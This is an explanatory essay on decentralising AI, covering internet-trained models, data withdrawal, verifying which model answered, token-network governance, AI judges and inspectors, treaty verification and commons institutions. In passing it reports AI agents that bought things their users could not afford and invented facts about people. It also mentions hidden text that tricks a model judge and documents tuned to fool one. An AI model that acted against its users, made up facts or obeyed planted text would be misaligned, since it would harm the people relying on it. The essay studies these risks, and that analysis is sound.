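Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Pluralis, a company that wants to use ordinary graphics cards instead, divides the model among many computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis split a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages. Each computer held one stage and passed its results to a computer holding the next. Over 40 days, 330 contributors took part, connecting and disconnecting their machines as they liked. The network did 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a data centre.

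Pluralis could have put the whole model together, because it ran every machine in the first and last stages and four in each other stage, and its own services saved copies of the model during training. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever has the complete model, but this was true only of the outside contributors.

Anyone could apply to join the run, but Pluralis set the rules and also ran the server that controlled admission. The server admitted at most 60 contributors at a time, and 404 of the 612 applicants never got in. It could also remove a contributor by refusing to renew its credentials. Pluralis had good reasons for these controls, since a slow computer delays everyone and a malicious one can damage the model.

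*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way to train and run a model without anyone assembling a complete copy. Contributors could then own the model jointly and charge for its use, which might pay for the next model. But dissenters could not leave with a copy, which they can do with an open-weight model or a blockchain, so whoever controlled admission to the network would have much more power over them.

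### How large are the largest runs?

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). Covenant-72B therefore took 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion operations, or about 4.8 × 10^23. The table compares several runs with xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of July 2025 whose training took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
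|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times as much |
| Consilience, first run | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 16,000 times as much |

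Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the leading models had been growing fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, then when Covenant-72B came out, the leaders were using about 3,000 times as much computing as it had.

Covenant-72B performs well for the amount of computing used to train it. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on some tests of common sense. These results are strong evidence that strangers can train a large model over the internet without ruining its quality. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B only roughly matched a model that was about three years old.

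Training on cheaper equipment is further behind. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on 16 separate graphics cards. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) reports tests on models of up to 1 billion parameters and says its approach would need new strategies to reach 70 billion. It also lists paying contributors over a long training run as an unsolved problem.

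Epoch AI found that the computing used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If that continued, and the leading developers' runs kept growing fivefold a year, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because somebody has to supply the computers. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, or 4% of what it took to train Grok 4. Bitcoin's miners, who are paid, have about $30 billion of equipment. AI chips bought for the same amount could train a model with about six times the computing used for Grok 4.

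People can also train an open model in one place. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, is training a model with 535 billion parameters and publishing its code, data recipe and failed experiments as it goes. The model uses only 23 billion parameters for any one token, so the run takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is more than five times as many as Covenant-72B took. A gift of computing from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife made the run possible, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Anyone can learn from the result, but another run of this size may depend on one donor.

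### Data that its owners can withdraw

All these projects mix their training data into one set of parameters. Suppose one hospital's records raise a parameter by 0.3 and another's then raise it by 0.5. The model stores only the total, 0.8, so nobody can tell what each hospital contributed. Subtracting 0.3 would not remove the first hospital's influence, because the second change started from a model that the first had already altered. Once someone copies the model, neither hospital can stop that person from using it.

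OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* argues that this adding and copying causes much of the concentration of power in AI. OpenMined is a non-profit led by the computer scientist Andrew Trask. Under *attribution-based control*, data owners would decide how much to contribute to each answer, and users would decide which sources to rely on.

In an interview with the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Trask described how this might work. Each owner would keep a separate model trained on its own data, and the system would combine these models only when someone asked a question. Encrypted computation would stop users from copying the models. A network of personal recommendations would help users find sources they had reason to trust.

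Suppose three hospitals' models estimate a patient's chance of having a rare disease at 20%, 30% and 70%. With equal weights, the average is 40%. If the third hospital withdraws, or a doctor who doesn't trust it leaves its model out, the average becomes 25%, and nobody has to retrain a model.

Models trained separately miss patterns that show up only when the data are combined. If 20 hospitals have each seen five cases of a disease, a model trained on all 100 may learn to recognise it when none of the separate models can. Withdrawal also affects only future answers, so someone who has collected enough old ones could use them to train a rival model, unless the system limits what each answer reveals.

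OpenMined's introduction reports no results from a working system, and Trask said that the cryptography was "still coming together". Parts of the idea do work in FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025. Data owners train separate modules, and whoever runs the model can leave any of them out. But the operator has copies of the modules, so an owner who wants to withdraw one depends on the operator to leave it out.

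If the rest of attribution-based control can be made to work, it would weaken an important argument for central control. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of a café chain, AI favours central ownership by letting headquarters copy what local managers know. With attribution-based control, headquarters could use a manager's knowledge to forecast demand, but would lose access to it if the manager left and withdrew it. That is close to the case in which local ownership is better no matter how valuable coordination is. But headquarters could refuse to hire managers who would not sign over their data, so managers would also need bargaining power or legal rights.

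### Checking which model answered

Someone who uses a model on a stranger's computer may also be unable to tell which model is running. The operator could promise a model with 70 billion parameters, run one with 7 billion, and keep the money saved. The smaller model's answers might still look reasonable.

Cheating is easier to detect in training. In Covenant-72B, a program called Gauntlet tested participants' changes on small samples of text to see whether they reduced the model's errors. A participant whose changes helped more with random text than with its assigned text got a negative score, since it had probably copied someone else's work.

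There are three main methods for checking an AI's answers. The overhead figures below come from zkLLM (Sun and colleagues, 2024), tests of Nvidia's H100 chip (Zhu and colleagues, 2024), and TOPLOC (the company Prime Intellect, 2025). Newer systems may well have lower overhead.

| Method | Reported cost | Size of model | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Up to 15 minutes to prove one run | 13 billion parameters | The mathematics and the software |
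| Attestation by the chip | Less than 7% slower for most questions | Up to 70 billion | The chip maker, and whoever has the chip |
| Re-running a sample | Each check up to 100 times faster than the original answer | About 8 to 10 billion | The people who do the checking |

Zero-knowledge proofs were far too slow for conversation at these speeds, but they might suit a single important decision, such as a ruling on an insurance claim. Attestation adds very little overhead, but a stranger who has the chip may tamper with it.

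Re-running samples is the most practical method for a network of strangers. A checker can read a finished answer all at once, which is much faster than writing it one token at a time. Suppose checkers test 1% of answers, and cheating saves the operator a tenth of a cent per answer. On average, a cheating operator will be caught after 100 answers, having saved 10 cents. Losing a deposit larger than that would make cheating unprofitable, as long as the checkers are honest and the operator can't predict which answers they will test.

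The checkers need their own copy of the model, so outsiders can use this method only on open-weight models. For a closed model, they would need the owner to provide a proof or an attestation. All three methods show only that the promised model produced an answer, not that the answer is correct.

### Who runs the token networks?

Covenant-72B's participants earned tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for AI work. By March 2026, Bittensor had 128 subnets, or separate markets for tasks such as generating text, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Each subnet gives 41% of its new tokens to the "miners" who do the work, 41% to the "validators" who score it, and 18% to the subnet's owner. Because the network creates these tokens, it can pay people before it has any customers, but the tokens are worth something only while others want to buy them.

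Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined two years of records covering 121,567 wallets (accounts that hold tokens). In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake (locked-up tokens). In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets were enough for a majority of the stake. Miners' pay correlated much more strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match) than with their performance (0.1 to 0.3).

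Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, so they have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor. But their data come from a public blockchain, which others can check, and they report that older and larger subnets were less concentrated. The data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the figures may have improved since.

A dispute in April 2026 raised doubts about who controlled the Bittensor network as a whole. Covenant AI left the network a month after publishing its model, and its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre". Three people had to approve upgrades, but Dare said co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports. Dare also accused Steeves of stopping token payments to Covenant's subnets and selling tokens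 to pressure the company. Steeves denied forcing Covenant out and said he had no power to stop the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

Both men had money and reputations at stake. According to Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre*, a whistleblowers' website claimed that 38 of 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure that Steeves controlled. If so, the three-person group formally shared power, but Steeves held most of it. Covenant could leave with its work because it had published the model for anyone to use. Holders of Bittensor's token had less protection, and its price fell by 15% within two hours.

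Gonka, a newer network, pays people to run models. Its founders, David and Daniil Liberman, call it "community-governed" in *We watched social media concentrate* (2026). But they give no figures for its prices, its size or how votes are divided, so their article is evidence of what they hope to build, not of who controls it.

### Does a dispersed network have to match the leaders?

The main objection to all these projects is that they are too slow or too expensive to limit the power of the leading companies. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open models, takes up 1,500 gigabytes, so running it would require at least 47 home graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. If passing data from one card to the next took 28 milliseconds, the typical delay for a contributor to Pluralis-8B, each token would take about 1.3 seconds and a 500-token answer would take about 11 minutes. The network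 could work on many answers at once, but this wouldn't shorten the wait for each user.

The Libermans reply that a dispersed network only has to make the big cloud companies "optional", not beat them. Suppose a cloud company spends $2 an hour to run a chip, and a dispersed network can offer the same service for $3. If customers can switch, the cloud company can't charge them more than $3, even if none ever switch.

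That works only if the network has room for the customers who want to switch. If it can serve only one customer in a hundred, the cloud company can charge $5 an hour, lose that customer, and make an hourly profit of $297 from the other 99. At $3 it would have made $100 from all of them. The alternative can therefore be worse than the leaders' service, but it needs enough capacity to take a substantial share of their customers.

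The best way to run models without a single owner is probably for many independent companies, universities and towns to each run a complete open-weight model on their own servers. This avoids the delays of spreading one model across thousands of homes, and still leaves no single operator in charge. The best open models are only months behind the closed ones, but their users depend on companies such as Moonshot to keep publishing new models.

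Training over the internet would matter most if those companies stopped. Today it could offer only something like Covenant-72B in their place, which is too weak to compete for most valuable work. Epoch AI expects dispersed projects to produce larger open models that trail the leaders, and points out that such projects would also limit what governments can regulate by watching large data centres. A network that no company can shut down could keep a useful model available to everyone, including people whom a government has good reason to stop from using it.

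## AI as a means of making and checking agreements

Strangers who train a model together can use a program to detect participants who cheat. More capable AI might detect cheating in many other kinds of agreements. If it made relying on strangers easy and safe enough, it would weaken one of the oldest reasons for central authority.

Take the buyer in Kenya who wants a ship from an unfamiliar South Korean yard. AI could help her in four roles:

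- A negotiator contacts hundreds of yards for her and bargains with their agents.
- An auditor reads the yard's accounts, and the code of any smart contract that will hold her payment.
- A judge, which both sides chose in advance, reads the contract and the inspection reports and decides who pays if the ship leaks.
- An inspector examines the yard's secret designs and tells her only whether they meet her requirements.

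Lower costs would matter most for small deals, which are not worth taking to arbitration. If an AI judge charged $20, a buyer who had lost $5,000 would bring the case. But winning would gain her nothing unless a court made the seller pay or she could be paid from a deposit the seller had made.

### Cheap negotiation and broken promises

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who have clear rights and can bargain at no cost can settle many conflicts without a government deciding for them. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) applies this argument to creative work. AI agents would find each other, agree on a price within limits their owners had set, and block access for anyone who had not paid.

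Often, though, a deal fails because each side would gain by breaking it, not because bargaining costs too much. Suppose two companies agree to test their products for longer before release. Each earns 10 if both keep the agreement and 6 if neither does. If only one breaks it, that company earns 12 and the other earns 4. Each company does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, and an AI that drafts it for free doesn't change that. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes the same point about companies that replace workers with AI. A system that always detected a breach and took a deposit of more than 2 from the company responsible would make keeping the agreement the better choice for both. AI may therefore help more by checking agreements than by negotiating them.

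*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can write their own contracts. Two copies of a model each tried to cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the right colour for every step. A player who took the shortest route without help scored 70, and one who never reached the goal scored nothing. On half of the 80 boards, one player could finish alone while the other needed a chip from it. An equal swap of chips would leave the stronger player with 70, so it had no reason to help. If the weaker player promised it 10 points, the stronger player would finish with 80 and the weaker with 60.

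The agents negotiated in ordinary language. In some versions, another model then turned their terms into code. In one version, that model reread the conversation before each move and decided whether a promise applied. Wyse and colleagues found that such contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. The experiment is evidence that AI can write and interpret agreements, but it didn't test whether AI can make anyone keep them, because the game enforced the contracts by moving chips or points automatically.

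Agents may also fail the people they represent. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers' agents negotiated with sellers' agents over consumer products, and some bought things their users could not afford. Like the merchant in Fustat whose agent sold flax in Palermo, a user who can't follow the bargaining has trouble judging whether the agent acted in their interest.

### Two rivals and one inspector

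An investor will not pay for an idea without seeing it, but an inventor who reveals it risks having it used without payment. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that AI agents examine the idea inside protected hardware and disclose it only if the agents reach a deal. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general arrangement, in which a model that both sides have agreed on reads their secrets and may give only a few permitted answers.

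Suppose two battery companies would pool their research if they knew they were developing the same electrolyte, but neither will reveal its recipe first. They could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a model and its exact instructions, which are to answer YES if both sets of files describe the same main ingredient, and otherwise NO.
2. They load both into protected hardware, which signs a statement of what it is running.
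3. Each company encrypts its files so that only this hardware can read them.
4. The model compares the files, and a separate program blocks any output except YES or NO.
5. Both companies receive the answer, and the hardware erases everything else.

Older cryptographic methods could compare the recipes if each were a number in a standard format. The files instead contain laboratory notes, emails and half-finished reports. Nobody could write an exact rule for comparing these, but a capable model can read them.

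One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a company that could choose 20 questions could identify one possibility among a million. A company could also submit a fake file containing a recipe it suspects its rival of using, and a YES would confirm the guess. The companies should therefore agree on one question in advance and publish hashes of their files, so that a court could later check what each had submitted.

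Mistakes are harder to prevent. Suppose one pair of companies in ten has the same ingredient, and the model recognises 90% of real matches but wrongly reports a match for 5% of the other pairs. Among 1,000 pairs, it answers YES to 90 real matches and 45 false ones, so a third of the YES answers are wrong. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a colouring puzzle, and it was right only 35% of the time. Today's models are much better, but nobody can prove that a model will judge correctly, whereas mathematicians can prove that a protocol is sound. A dishonest company could also hide text in its files that tricks the model into answering NO.

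AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined have tried a similar arrangement. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how they tested a model on biology questions inside protected hardware, using a set-up designed to hide the model from AISI and the questions from Anthropic. The test took less than two hours. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and public questions, so the test showed that the procedure works, but not that it can withstand a determined attempt to get the secrets.

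### Buterin's proposals

ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026) reports that on 9 February 2026 Buterin described four ways in which AI and Ethereum could support each other. He wants people to be able to use AI without trusting its provider, and AI agents to hire each other, post deposits and settle disputes. He also wants models on people's own computers to check code for them, and AI to help people vote and trade in more complicated ways.

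In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin work out how users can pay for AI without letting the provider link their requests. A user deposits money once and attaches a numbered ticket to each request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the deposit covers it. Each ticket reserves the most that the request could cost, and the provider refunds whatever the request doesn't use. With a $100 deposit, a $1 maximum and an actual cost of 20 cents per request, these refunds let the user make 496 requests instead of 100.

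The scheme punishes anyone who uses a ticket twice by exposing their secret key, and anyone who works out the key can take the deposit. Each ticket stands for a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key. One request reveals one point on the line, which is consistent with any key, but a second request with the same ticket reveals another point, and two points determine the line. If the points are (2, 13) and (5, 22), the slope is 3 and the key is 7. Real keys are far larger, but the arithmetic is similar.

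A second deposit discourages users from breaking the provider's rules, for instance by asking for help with a weapon. The provider can destroy this deposit but cannot keep it, so it has no financial reason to make false accusations. In reply to the proposal, a former Hugging Face engineer objected that the length and timing of answers could still link a user's requests. Others said the questions themselves would reveal who was asking, and that few customers would want the service.

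Checking code with a local model would help people who now approve transactions they cannot read. They would depend less on the company whose website prepared the transaction, but more on whoever made the model. Using AI for voting involves a similar trade-off. Most DAO members don't vote, partly because they lack time to study every proposal. An AI that knew a member's views could study them all. But if most members used the same model, its developer could influence thousands of votes at once.

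### What agents are actually doing

Agents that deal with strangers need common standards. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) matches the main standards to the problems they address. Anthropic's MCP connects an agent to a tool or service, Coinbase's x402 lets it pay, and Ethereum's ERC-8004 gives it an identity and a public record of reviews. No standard yet settles who gets a resource that many agents want.

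Payment figures make the agent economy look much larger than it is. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain, over 280 days to June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, averaging about 32 cents each. In 21% of them, the money returned to the payer or moved in a closed loop, and in another 64% it moved between linked accounts. Only $188,000 demonstrably reached an identifiable service, though up to $20.3 million might have been genuine. Payment companies cover the network fees, so anyone can inflate the number of payments almost for free.

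Identity has the same weakness. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found about 173,000 agents registered under ERC-8004 on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file and a working service. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of being fake accounts under common control, and it typically cost less than six cents to fabricate or destroy a reputation. Unlike a Maghribi trader who spread a false accusation, a fake reviewer has no reputation of their own to lose. ERC-8004 also provides for independent checks of agents' work, which would be harder to fake, but Xiong and colleagues found that these checks were not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

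### Can agents share?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when people's agents compete for something they must share. It compared one agent serving everyone with separate agents, each serving one person, across 77 scenarios. In one task, agents divided a computing budget that was too small for all the work. In others, they merged software changes before a deadline, found appointments for urgent patients at a full clinic, or arranged group meals and trips.

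The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5. The figures for the first two tasks are shares of the best possible result. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Task | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could exchange messages | Separate agents with extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | With a leader told to rank jobs by value, better than one agent in groups of 4 or 8 |
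| Software changes | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In the group bookings, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. The separate agents mostly failed through inattention. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but often had not read it yet. In the computing task, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything at all fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. Agents in the Claude groups also invented facts about people in more than half of their bookings.

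These results are weaker evidence for central coordination than they first appear, because the single agent had no interests of its own and users had no reason to lie to it, which is rarely true of a government or a dominant company. Shared rules also worked well without a leader. In the clinic, it was enough to tell every agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives. Someone still had to write those rules, but that person did not have to make each decision. Paliskara and colleagues did not test agents whose owners wanted to cheat each other, and cooperation would be harder in that case.

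### Agreements about AI itself

Rival AI developers or states might agree to limit training or to test models before release, but each would need to know that the other was not secretly gaining an advantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking the computing a party declares from searching for computing it hides. The table lists what the parties would have to establish.

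| What the parties must establish | How they might check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Factory and sales records, satellite images, power use | Untraced chips in small buildings |
| What a known data centre did | Recorded traffic between chips, power sensors, repeating part of the work | Forbidden work disguised as permitted work |
| Whether a model meets the rules | Agreed tests inside protected hardware | Abilities that the tests miss |

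Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent forms of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. If they were fully independent and each missed half of all violations, one violation in 64 would escape all six. States could already use whistleblowers, interviews and spying, but nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the equipment. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attestation is better suited to checking a single chip than a leading training run, which uses many thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a data centre's traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust, but this would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

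The hardest part is finding hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have known owners too, but perhaps a million do not. Satellites can usually find a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips by its cooling equipment, unless someone conceals it. A site with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or a supermarket from above, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

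How much this matters depends on the limit. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 hidden chips would reach that limit in 29 days. They would need about 40 years to match the computing used to train Grok 4. A limit on only the largest runs is therefore much easier to check. But better training methods keep reducing the computing that a dangerous model requires, so the limit would have to fall over time.

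An AI inspector could make declared work easier to check. It could read millions of lines of code and training records, and tell a rival government only whether the work broke the rules. But it could read only what the side being inspected gave it, so it would not find hidden chips.

Some promises give inspectors almost nothing to check. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work. Inspectors who count a country's chips cannot tell whether an officer thought about a strike before approving it. Verification also cannot make a country want a deal whose terms are bad for it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement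 that keeps it permanently in second place.

### Who controls the judge?

Whoever supplies an AI judge gains some of the power that a court would have had. If one company's model settled disputes worth $100 billion a year, a hidden bias that changed 1% of the outcomes by value would shift $1 billion a year. An open-weight model gives some protection because both sides can test it on old cases before they accept it. But a dishonest party can also try thousands of versions of a document in private until one fools the model. That is harder to do with a closed model, but both sides have to trust its owner. The two sides could submit their evidence and then draw the judge by lot from several models, which would help with both problems if the models came from independent developers.

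Only a few companies make the most capable models, so many AI judges and negotiators may share the same faults. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same information, and too many of them chose the same resource. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6 jobs out of 8. When each agent also received a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine received the same number, it fell to 5.1. Different numbers can stop identical agents from crowding together, but they cannot correct a mistake that every copy makes, so appealing one copy's decision to another copy offers little protection against such mistakes.

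Verification can also concentrate power. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors might steal secrets or gain too much control, especially if the equipment that monitors chips can also switch them off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Making agreements easier also helps people whose agreements harm everyone else. Cartels often collapse because a member secretly undercuts the agreed price. An AI inspector could read every member's invoices and tell the other members only whether someone had cheated. Officers plotting a coup risk arrest if they ask the wrong colleague to join. Each could instead tell an AI in confidence whether they would take part, and it would reveal their names only if enough others agreed. Officers who wanted to resist an unlawful order could find each other in the same way, so the effect on power would depend partly on which group was allowed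 to use the system.

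## Institutions that divide authority over AI

A few companies may go on making the best AI models, no matter how easy it becomes for strangers to make agreements, but other people can still share authority over those models. A hospital can refuse to use a model, a court can make its developer pay for the harm the model does, and a regulator can keep it off the market. People who want to divide authority this way disagree about who should have these powers.

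### Should communities own AI?

Groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) want to move authority from companies and regulators to the people AI affects most. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay critical of this movement, lists the movement's main demands. Affected communities would make the decisions and jointly own small models built for particular tasks. Some systems, usually facial recognition and autonomous weapons, would be banned.

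Much of the movement's case rests on local knowledge. DAIR paid data workers in Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany to document their working conditions. A Kenyan who moderates content for one of Meta's contractors knows things about the job's psychological toll that a researcher at an American university cannot. AI Now argues that a few dominant companies have shaped the field, including the belief that bigger models are better. If so, a regulator who only checks finished models leaves those companies to decide what to build.

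Cosmos Institute objects that nobody has said which community should decide. The people affected by a chatbot with a billion users do not live in one place, and those who attend meetings are mostly activists, academics and professionals. Community-owned models would also need someone to pay for computers, set standards and settle disputes. The institute borrows Karl Marx's reply to the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that a change of owner does not decentralise production if the process itself has to be centralised.

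The objections about membership and capture are strong. The objection about production goes too far, since strangers have already trained a 72-billion-parameter model together, though it was years behind the leading models. The essay also cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as an example of what bigger models can do for the public. But AlphaFold 2 was built for one task and has fewer than 100 million parameters, so it better supports the case for small models.

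### Many limited authorities

Cosmos Institute prefers many institutions with limited powers to one owner of any kind. Its essay draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, who visited the United States in the 1830s and found Americans forming associations for every purpose. Each association had authority over only part of a member's life, so people could appeal from one to another. The essay also cites *Federalist* 51, a 1788 defence of the American constitution, which argued that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition".

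Under this approach, cancer doctors' professional bodies would set the rules for using AI in cancer care, because their members learn what works by using it. Insurers could charge more to doctors who ignored those rules, and public hospitals could refuse to buy tools that broke them. Governments would handle problems that no profession can, such as the theft of a leading model's weights.

The essay concedes that none of this changes who makes the leading models, but expresses hope that developers who have to satisfy many institutions will find it harder to capture any one regulator. One weakness of this approach, according to *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), is that rules about how people use AI often arrive after developers have made design choices that are hard to undo. A doctors' association can reject a model, but it can't inspect how a closed model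 was trained or stop the developer from using it internally.

### The irrigators of Valencia

The essay takes much of its evidence from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied shared pastures, forests, fisheries and canals. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) described groups that had looked after such resources for centuries. Many economists had expected people to ruin shared resources unless a state or private owners took control.

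One example is the farmland around Valencia, in eastern Spain, where farmers on seven canals run their own irrigation. When water is fairly scarce, which is most of the time, the system works as follows:

1. Every two or three years, the farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land there.
2. Water reaches the farms in a fixed order. Farmers may take what their crops need but may not waste any, and anyone who isn't ready misses a turn.
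3. Guards patrol the canal. The next farmer in line also keeps watch while waiting for water.
4. The syndics hear complaints every Thursday outside the cathedral. There are no lawyers, the syndic of the canal concerned steps aside, and the others decide at once.
5. The same syndics can then hold a second meeting about matters that affect all seven canals, such as when to switch to the rules for low water.

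Ostrom calls this last feature *nested* governance. The users of each canal manage it themselves, and a higher level deals only with what the separate groups cannot settle on their own.

Records of fines survive from 1443 and 1486 for Castellón, a district with a similar system. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had 25 chances a year to steal water, and the records show about 200 thefts a year. That is 0.8% of the opportunities, or 3.2% if the guards missed three thefts out of four. Theft was this rare even though the fines were a few pennies at most and stolen water could sometimes save a whole crop.

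A builder will cheat if it expects to gain more from cheating than it would lose from the penalty. The irrigators mostly didn't cheat, and Ostrom thinks this is because people will follow burdensome rules as long as they believe that others do. A small fine shows the offender that someone noticed and shows everyone else that the rules still work.

### Are AI users like irrigators?

Ostrom identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to share. The table applies them to AI.

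| Condition | Valencia | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Particular fields on a particular canal | Almost anyone can be a user |
| Benefits match contributions | Water in proportion to irrigated land | Developers earn the money, while others may suffer the harm |
| Those affected help make the rules | Farmers elect the syndic | Developers write most of the rules |
| Monitors answer to users | Guards work for the syndic, and farmers watch too | Outsiders cannot see inside closed models |
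| Penalties rise with the offence | Small fines that vary with the offence | Possible, from warnings to bans |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | A weekly court without lawyers | Mostly slow and expensive courts |
| The state accepts the group's right to organise | Kings left the canals largely to local bodies | True of many professions, but users rarely have such bodies |
| Nested levels | Farm, canal, council of canals | Hospital, profession, state, treaty |

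The comparison between AI and shared irrigation is weakest on the conditions that give people a reason to watch each other. A farmer who steals water leaves less for the next farmer, who therefore watches the gate, but a hospital that misuses a model usually takes nothing from the hospital down the road, which has little reason to report it. The comparison fits better where people share something they can use up or spoil, such as a university's computing budget or a pool of patient records.

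Ostrom returned to the eight conditions in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009). Of 33 later studies that tested them, 24 supported them, four were neutral and five were negative. This is good evidence about shared natural resources, but none of the studies concerned anything like AI. Ostrom also acknowledges that a local elite sometimes makes most of the rules and then tends to benefit from them.

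That may have happened around Valencia. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, finds that irrigators had considerable local autonomy, but that research on the thirteenth to eighteenth centuries does not confirm that their associations were democratic or run by ordinary peasants. According to *Las instituciones de riego en la España del este* (2011), most Spanish specialists also doubt that irrigators could change the rules themselves. A king can leave decisions to a district without giving its poorer farmers a say.

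Professional bodies pose the same danger. One reader of the Cosmos essay commented that taxi drivers might call self-driving cars unsafe when their real worry was losing their jobs. A North Carolina licensing board made up mostly of practising dentists did something similar when it ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that competition law applied to the board. Professions know a lot about how AI performs in their work, but they also have a stake in how it is judged. Patients, who have the most to lose, should have seats on such bodies too, as Ostrom's third condition implies.

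### Plurality

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl, who leads a research group at Microsoft, want technology to help people with different interests decide together. They call this plurality, and the chapter *What is ⿻?* in their book *Plurality* defines it as "technology for collaboration across social difference". In his review of the book, *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024), Buterin explains that Weyl sees plurality as a way to avoid both conflict between groups and rule by a small technical elite.

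One tool is Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with each other's statements but cannot reply to them. It gives prominence to statements that appeal to opposing groups. Suppose 600 people belong to one group and 400 to another. Statement A has the support of 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, while statement B has the support of 55% of each. A has more supporters, 580 to 550. But if each statement's score is its share of support in one group multiplied by its share in the other, B scores higher, 0.30 to 0.09.

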